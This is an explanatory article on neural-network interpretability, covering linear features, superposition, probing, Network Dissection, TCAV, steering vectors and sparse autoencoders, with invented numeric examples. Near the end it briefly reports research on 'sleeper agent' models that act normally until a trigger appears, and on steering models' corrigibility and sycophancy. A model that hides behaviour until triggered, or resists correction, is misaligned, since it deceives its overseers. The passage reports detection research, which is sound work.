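# Interpreting nameable and unnamed features in neural networks

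## What a feature is and what it means to name one

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Researchers usually try to break the network's activity into features, which are units of information such as "this text is in Arabic" or "there is a dog's snout here". Most of the features they have studied in detail match ideas people already had. The rest of the activity may consist of similar features that nobody has described yet, or of something people have no ideas for.

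### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. Researchers call the list at a given layer for a given input an activation. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. A neuron is one entry in an activation, at least in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

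An activation with *d* entries is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a direction in that space as a linear combination, or weighted sum, of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. The dot product measures how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. The best-known hint that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

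The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, distinguish two versions. On the weak version, some concepts correspond to directions. On the strong version all of them do, and an activation $h(x)$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

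where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature *i* and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on input *x*. The weak version has a good deal of support, since researchers have found many directions that they can both read and push on with predictable results. The strong version looks doubtful. Barez and colleagues list several kinds of counterexample, including features spread over interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

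What counts as a feature is less settled than the geometry. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it makes an arbitrary mixture of cat and car as much a feature as cat. The second, "any property people can understand", fits the examples researchers had found but is too narrow. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, might pick up an important chemical structure that no chemist initially understands. They tentatively settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, so by definition no feature can lie beyond human understanding. The wider sense of the word leaves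 that possibility open, because it covers any unit of information inside a network, usually modelled as a direction, whether or not people have a word for it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Naming features would be fairly easy if each had its own neuron, because one could collect the inputs that activate the neuron and see what they share. This sometimes works, but Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property common to all three and concluded that there was none. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons also make the connections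 between them harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features in a two-neuron layer are enough to show how. Place their directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

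$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths *x* into a shorter list $h = Wx$, where the columns of *W* are the feature directions, and then recover the original as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. With three unit-length directions spaced 120° apart in a plane, the dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If the bias *b* is zero and only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then *h* is (1, 0) and $W^T h$ is (1, −½, −½). ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input.

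When the first two features are on together, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers the right pair at half strength. If all three are on, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are on. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and they rarely occur together.

ReLU makes it worthwhile to represent more features than there are dimensions. In a purely linear network with equally important features, leaving one out adds 1 to Elhage and colleagues' measure of error. Overlap adds the square of the dot product for every ordered pair of features, which for the triangle is six times ¼, or 1.5, so dropping the third feature gives a lower error. With ReLU, and one feature on at a time, negative overlap adds no error, so the triangle's error falls to zero, while dropping a feature still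 adds 1. Trained networks also represented more features as the features became sparser. Given five features and two dimensions, they kept only the two most important when features were always present. At 80% sparsity they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they arranged all five in a pentagon. In *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*.

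Both neurons in the triangle are polysemantic. The first changes with all three features, while the second rises with the second feature and falls with the third. Neither neuron has a simple description, even if each feature does. A neuron that nobody can name is therefore weak evidence that the network contains anything unnameable, since the person looking may have chosen the wrong axes. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that Lecomte and others (2024) produced polysemantic neurons in networks with plenty of room for their features, so polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition.

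### Feature, concept and label

Some disagreements about unnameable features arise because writers use "feature", "concept" and "label" loosely. A feature is something inside a network. A concept is a way of grouping cases, which a person, a network or both may have. A label is the word or short description that a person or a language model attaches to a feature.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets out conditions for connecting the first two. A concept separates the cases it applies to from those it does not, and it supports tasks. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. For part of a network to represent a concept, that part must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or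 altering it must remove or change the concept's contribution to the network's predictions. Labels tend to go wrong when a part passes only the activity test, which is common.

In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think this label implies too close a match with the human concept. They would add a subscript M, for machine, to "sentiment" as a reminder that the unit's grouping probably differs from the human one in systematic ways. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a feature whose label, "coffee", described only some of what it does, though the wrong label made no difference to the feature itself.

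Lacking a word is also different from lacking a concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between having a word and having a representation with Russian speakers, who must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English speakers have one basic word, "blue", but can still say "light blue" and be understood.

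Nameability comes in degrees, and *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to score it. A language model is given some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and is asked what the active ones share. A language model then marks new texts for that concept, and the score measures how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. A feature is nameable if a short description predicts its activity well, though someone has to decide how short and how well. Even a single component can be partly nameable. In the baseline model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines, nearly three quarters of a unit's response falls on tokens that no concept explains. A component with no name still has what the paper calls an address, the list of earlier components that write to it.

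### Three kinds of unnamed feature

Some features have no name only because nobody has studied them closely. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that at first puzzled them. Each one responds when one side of its patch of the image has fine texture and the other side is smooth. This contrast is a useful cue for the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Nobody had predicted such a feature, but the researchers found it simple once they understood it, and they named the neurons high-low frequency detectors.

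Other features have a description, but only a long or a mathematical one. Engels and others, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and use its geometry to do modular arithmetic, such as counting forward past Sunday. The circle has no everyday name, but an equation can describe it. Chess concepts can be harder to describe. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted directions from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and illustrated each with positions. In one position, most players would continue the attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The researchers offer "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" as a rough description and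 warn that labels oversimplify these concepts. Even so, four top grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples.

The last possibility is a feature for which people have no adequate concept, so no available description would convey what it distinguishes. Pierucci and colleagues call these xeno-representations and propose them as a hypothesis to test, with suggestive precedents but no confirmed case. An electronic nose, for instance, records the joint response of an array of gas sensors over time, and a network trained on those signals may draw stable distinctions that match no human smell. In work by Ilyas and others (2019), image classifiers appeared to use predictive texture patterns that people do not use. Freiesleben cites this work and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues allow that any concept may have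 a description in ordinary language, however long and cumbersome. If they are right, features that seem to lack an adequate concept just have very long descriptions, and the practical question is whether anyone could use them. Human concepts also change over time. "Smartphone" was not one a century ago, and the chess ideas arguably became human concepts once the grandmasters could apply them.

These distinctions matter because each case needs a different remedy: more looking, better mathematics, or new concepts. Writers often treat the three cases as one. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter chess network. They could detect human concepts such as center control with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, whose representations they call "alien". The drop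 shows that the concepts they tested are harder to detect in the deeper layers, but those layers could still hold human concepts they didn't test, or intricate combinations of familiar ones. Schut and colleagues openly merge two of the cases, using "superhuman knowledge" both for new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge and for knowledge people do not have.

The word "unknown" can also mislead. When Peng and colleagues write of discovering unknown concepts, they mean concepts that the researcher could not have specified beforehand. In their example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline. Finding such concepts is not evidence about concepts that people lack.

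### Machine concepts and human concepts

A diagram by the interpretability researcher Been Kim frames much of the debate. It has two overlapping circles, M for what machines represent and H for what humans represent. The overlap, M∩H, contains what both represent, H−M what only humans represent, and M−H what only machines represent. Kim presented it in a 2022 talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim put move 37 in the machine-only region. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, startled commentators with this move in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. In the talk's abstract, ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, Kim says the ultimate goal is a language that would let people learn from AI.

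Move 37 vividly illustrates the idea of a machine concept that humans lack, but it is weak evidence that such concepts exist. Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo may have used a general concept that people don't yet understand. A surprising move could also come from familiar ideas and a deeper search. Hewitt and colleagues also expect that most concepts in M∩H, the overlap between machine and human concepts, would turn out on inspection to differ between machines and humans.

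Pierucci and colleagues instead draw H entirely inside M. Their H contains only the model's representations that people can interpret, so human concepts the model lacks don't appear in the diagram. The region of interest is still M without H, but H means something different in the two papers.

### Four views on how to proceed

Four tools recur throughout this research. Probing trains a small classifier on activations and human labels to test whether a concept can be detected from the activations. Steering adds a direction to a network's activations to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a unit or direction, or fixes it at a reference value, to see what the network loses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature.

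Researchers disagree about where to begin, partly because probing requires a concept in advance and the other three methods do not. Some start from concepts people already have, such as refusal or sentiment, and ask where and how the network represents them. Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to discover features first and looking for names afterwards. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can locate a feature, measure it and establish its effects without saying what it means in human terms. Hewitt and colleagues, and Schut and colleagues in chess, hold that when people lack a concept, they should learn it from the machine.

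## Starting from concepts people already have

The most common way to study a network's features is to start with a concept that already has a name. A researcher who wants to know how a language model handles French, sentiment or refusal already knows what counts as an example of that concept. The argument for this approach rests on four things that a name provides.

Starting from a concept people already have, such as "French", gives researchers ways to show that a claim about a network is false. Anyone who reads French can label texts as French or not French. English translations of the same texts can serve as a contrast set, since they change the language but keep the subject matter. Pushing the network's activations along a "French" direction should produce French words, and if it doesn't, the label was wrong. Other people can also check the label using their own texts, because they already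 know what "French" means.

### Fitting a linear probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts probing among the prominent methods for analysing language models and reviews its limitations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation *h* and turns it into a probability:

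$$p(\text{French} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to fit the labels, while the network itself stays fixed. The weights then form a direction in activation space. A cruder method skips the training and subtracts one average activation from another:

$$v = \mu_{\text{French}} - \mu_{\text{English}}.$$

Here is an invented example, with two neurons and eight texts.

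| Text | Language | Activation | Score, $v^\top h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | French | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Recipe | French | (4, 1) | 6 |
| News report | French | (6, 5) | 2 |
| News report | French | (7, 5) | 4 |
| Recipe | English | (1, 3) | −4 |
| Recipe | English | (1, 4) | −6 |
| News report | English | (5, 6) | −2 |
| News report | English | (5, 7) | −4 |

The French texts average (5, 3) and the English ones (3, 5), so *v* is (2, −2). The point halfway between the averages, (4, 4), scores 0, so the probe classifies a text as French when its score is positive. It classifies all eight texts correctly, whereas a cut-off on either neuron alone classifies at most six correctly. Since the probe was built from these texts, a fair test needs new ones. Two more French texts, at (5, 2) and (4, 5), score 6 and −2, and two more English texts, at (2, 5) and (3, 4), score −6 and −2. The probe classifies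 three of these four correctly, an accuracy of 75%.

### Control tasks

High accuracy may mean that the activations clearly mark the property, or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to tell how much the probe contributes. They worked with parts of speech and with ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so that "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. No knowledge of grammar helps with such tags, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

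$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger probe could learn almost any tagging of the vocabulary, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo.

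Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy at 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

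A high score on a control task is a reason for caution about a probe, but it can partly reflect what the network represents. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Activations usually encode which word is present, which is all the control task requires.

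### Network Dissection

Researchers use a probe to look for a concept anywhere in a layer, but with Network Dissection they take one unit at a time and look for the concept that fits it best. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers whose units each produce a map of activations, with one number per location in the image. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked where nearly 1,200 concepts appear, from colours and textures to lamps and whole scenes.

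For each unit *k*, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image and marked the region $M_k$ above the threshold. Then they compared it with the region $L_c$ labelled with concept *c*, adding up over all the relevant images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

This is the intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. If a unit's marked regions cover 60 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 100, and 40 pixels belong to both, the combined area is 120 pixels and the score is one third. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, or 4% of the combined area. They report that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

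An experiment in "Network Dissection" is good evidence that the concept names given to units reflect something about the network. The researchers rotated the axes of a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted to undo it would classify images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. If people could read a concept into any direction, the number should have stayed about the same.

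The labels were less reliable. Among units that people could interpret, human raters found Network Dissection's label descriptive for 71% in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and a unit that matches a concept missing from the dataset scores badly however familiar the concept is. The philosopher Tim Räz regards this as a case of the "bad lot" problem, in which the best explanation on a limited list may still be false. He adds in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) that even finding the right region of an image does not establish what the network is responding to, since where people see a plane, it may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

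### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as "striped", influences a prediction, such as "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The concept vector $v_C$ is the unit-length direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

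Next comes the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the network's score for a class changes as the activation moves a tiny distance along the concept vector. If $z_k(h)$ is the score for class *k* given activation *h*, then for an input *x*

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z_k(h(x) + \epsilon v_C) - z_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which this number is positive:

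$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

In the French example, suppose that the later layers compute the score for a French continuation as the first neuron's activation minus the second's. The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere and the unit-length French direction is (1, −1)/√2, so the derivative along that direction is √2 for every text and the TCAV score is 1.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check ruled out a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

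The researchers also tested TCAV where they could check the right answer independently. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched the results of this check. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. They identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

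Testing a model for concepts from a particular field lets experts in that field check how the model uses them. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often mistook grade 1 cases for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

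### The choice of examples

Two researchers can use the same word and the same method on the same network and still get different answers because they chose different examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene-classification network, once with each of two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. 60 of the neurons received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which is evidence against the explanation that these neurons are polysemantic.

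TCAV did no better. For 32 concepts that a classifier could learn reasonably well from either collection, the two concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the two vectors for the same concept were, on average, nearly perpendicular.

The invented French example shows how a probe can be accurate on one set of examples and wrong on another. Suppose the researcher had only the French recipes and the English news reports. The difference of means becomes (−1.5, −5.5), and with the cut-off halfway between the averages it separates those four texts perfectly. But it misclassifies all of the other four, because it mostly tracks the difference between recipes and news. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use sentiment and topic to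 make the general point that if two properties always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and only concepts that a classifier can learn easily. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects the fixtures first, which is implausible if fixtures are harder to learn than bathrooms. In their tests, concepts were often harder to learn than the scene classes they were supposed to explain. The median Broden concept scored 7.6% on a precision measure adjusted for how common each category is, against 37.5% for the scene classes. Räz proposes combining several methods and using synthetic datasets, in which the researcher controls what varies.

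Sometimes one name covers several things. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a distinct direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to refusals due to missing abilities or unclear requests. Steering with any of the directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. An analysis with SAEs suggested that all the kinds share a core of refusal latents, while other latents shape the style of each kind. "Refusal" was therefore a usable name for controlling the model, though it described the model only coarsely.

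### Information that is present but unused

A probe can show that information is available in an activation without showing that the network uses it. Suppose the later layers in the French example added the two neurons instead of subtracting one from the other. The probe would be just as accurate, but moving the activation along the probe's direction would not change the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created a similar situation in real networks. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. In one type of model, a probe still detected tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when training had included varied tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word embeddings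 the models started with. When the researchers trained on the full dataset but replaced these embeddings with random ones, the probe's accuracy in that type of model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

One remedy is to remove the information and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations and repeated the process until no linear probe could beat the best constant guess. For a single direction *w*, the deletion is

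$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With *w* = (2, −2), this turns the French recipe at (3, 1) and the English recipe at (1, 3) into the same activation, (2, 2), which no longer contains any information about the recipe's language.

Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their probe predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced word prediction accuracy.

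These results show that a probe's accuracy does not measure how important the information is to the network, but they do not prove that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. BERT had access to the word it had to predict when these figures were measured. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's prediction accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The researchers also suggest that BERT may process this information in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that a network may hold a second copy of the information or produce the same output in another way. Their survey describes another test, activation patching, in which the researcher copies the part of an activation that lies in the probe's direction from one input to another. If the output changes accordingly, the network uses the information along that direction.

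### Steering with a difference of means

Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. It changes the activation to $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where α sets the size of the push. Suppose the model continues in French with probability σ(first neuron − second neuron), which is σ(−3), or about 5%, for the new English text at (2, 5). Adding *v* = (2, −2) with α = 1 moves the activation to (4, 3) and raises the probability to σ(1), or about 73%, as expected from the direction's name. A push of the same length along (2, 2) moves the activation to (4, 7) and leaves the probability at 5%, which shows that the effect depends on the direction of the push.

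Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared ways of finding a direction for whether a statement is true. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then pushed Meta's LLaMA-2-13B along each probe's direction to try to make it treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true and true ones as false. On their scale, 0 means the push had no effect and 1 means the model treated the altered statements as confidently as real ones. A direction from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored 0.13 from false to true and 0.19 from true to false. The difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90, although the two probes had very similar accuracy. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that when the truth direction overlaps with another feature's, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap, which helps it classify statements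 but gives a worse direction to push along. The gap mostly disappeared in the larger LLaMA-2-70B.

Their study also shows the effect of adding a contrast set to the training data. "Paris" and "France" go together whether a sentence asserts the link or denies it, so a probe trained only on assertions may learn association instead of truth. Adding negated statements raised the difference-of-means scores in the 13B model to 0.85 and 0.97. But adding opposite statements lowered the scores when the statements were about which of two numbers is larger, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

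One direction was derived from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Its training had nothing to do with truth, but it still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, possibly because truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated on the Spanish statements. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but more than one name may fit that effect.

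Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the contrast into every example. They took multiple-choice questions and appended either the answer that showed a behaviour, $c_p$, or the one that showed its opposite, $c_n$, so that the two prompts differed by a single letter. They then averaged the differences in activation at that letter over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

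$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[ h(p, c_p) - h(p, c_n) \right].$$

The researchers tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, but it fell both when they added the sycophancy vector (to 0.60) and when they subtracted it (to 0.56). This counts as a failure only because adding a vector named for sycophancy should have raised the probability. Stronger steering degraded the text, so the researchers limited its strength.

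### The same example without labels

Without the "Text" and "Language" columns, the table of French and English texts is just eight pairs of numbers. A researcher can still find the direction along which they vary most, which is (1, 1). The variance along it is about 2.8 times that along (1, −1). This direction separates the recipes from the news reports, but nobody could tell that from the numbers. The perpendicular direction, (1, −1), is the language direction, though nothing marks it as more interesting than any other.

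The difference of means can no longer be computed, since there are no groups to average. Accuracy and selectivity are undefined without correct answers to compare with. The TCAV formula still works for any direction, but it would measure the influence of a direction whose meaning is unknown.

Steering remains possible, and adding (2, −2) still raises the probability of French from 5% to 73%. The researcher can measure how much the output changed, but without a prediction they can't tell whether the change was the expected effect or a side effect. Someone who read the output would soon notice the French and could restore the label, but only because they already have the concept of French.

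### Current practice

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly kept the named-concept methods and narrowed the claims they base on them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still follows Hewitt and Liang's recipe. It assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, relabels the dataset to match, and interprets the real score against the control score. Barez and colleagues (2026) recommend using control tasks and the simplest adequate probe, repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits, and testing causal relevance separately. In their view, a probe can establish that information is present, but a poor score does not show that it is absent.

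Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the evidence they need, using refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusals, this supports a causal claim, but only under the conditions tested. A claim that a particular change would have stopped a particular jailbreak needs evidence about that case. Joshi and colleagues argue that none of this evidence shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the finding will hold for new jailbreaks.

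For some purposes, it is enough to be able to decode a concept from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others (2024) on "sleeper agent" models, which are trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. The researchers took the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Their examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The resulting direction still separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score of over 99%, where chance is 50%, so knowing the concept in advance was enough to build the detector. MacDiarmid and others attribute this to the two kinds of input lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. The result is therefore better evidence that the detector works on these models than that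 its direction represents danger.

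## Finding features first and naming them afterwards

A researcher who starts from a name can find only the features she thought to look for. A probe for French will not reveal that the network also separates recipes from news reports, and nobody would have trained a probe for high-low frequency detectors before someone found them in InceptionV1. Some researchers therefore prefer to list a network's features with an unsupervised method, which needs no labels, and name them afterwards.

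*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) builds concept bottleneck models by finding features first and naming them afterwards. These models are image classifiers that detect a set of named concepts, then predict the class from those concepts alone. Designers usually pick the concepts in advance, often by asking a language model what is relevant to the task, and have no guarantee that the underlying network can detect them. Taking the concepts from the network itself avoids that problem, although some may have no obvious name.

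### Training a sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for making the list is the SAE. Its encoder turns an activation *h* with *D* entries into a list *z* of *M* latent values, where *M* is usually much larger than *D*. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the version that Peng and colleagues describe,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

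The encoder subtracts an offset and takes the dot product of the result with one set of weights per latent, so each latent works like an unlabeled linear probe. TopK sets all but the *K* largest values to zero, and ReLU zeroes any negative ones that remain. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$.

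An older version drops TopK and adds a penalty to the error instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

This is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of latent activity, so a latent stays on only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. With TopK the researcher fixes the maximum number of active latents, whereas with L1 the number varies from input to input. Without either method, an SAE with enough latents could copy the neurons. SAEs are trained to be sparse because a large body of text covers many concepts but a single sentence usually involves only a few.

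The eight unlabelled activations from the French example can illustrate the procedure, with weights picked by hand. The offset is their average, (4, 4). The example uses four latents with directions (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each latent's value is half the dot product of its direction with the activation after subtracting the offset. For the text at (3, 1), subtracting the offset gives (−1, −3), so the four values are 1, −1, −2 and 2. With *K* = 2, only the two largest values, 1 and 2, are kept. The decoder computes 1 × (1, −1) + 2 × (−1, −1) = (−1, −3) and adds back (4, 4) to get the original activation, (3, 1). It also reconstructs the other seven exactly.

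| Activation | Latent A, (1, −1) | Latent B, (−1, 1) | Latent C, (1, 1) | Latent D, (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (6, 5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (7, 5) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (5, 6) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (5, 7) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Nobody needs to read the texts until this point. The four that activate latent A are all in French, so "French" is a reasonable label for it. Latent B activates on English texts, C on news reports and D on recipes. A real SAE can have over 100,000 latents, so language models usually read the texts and write the labels.

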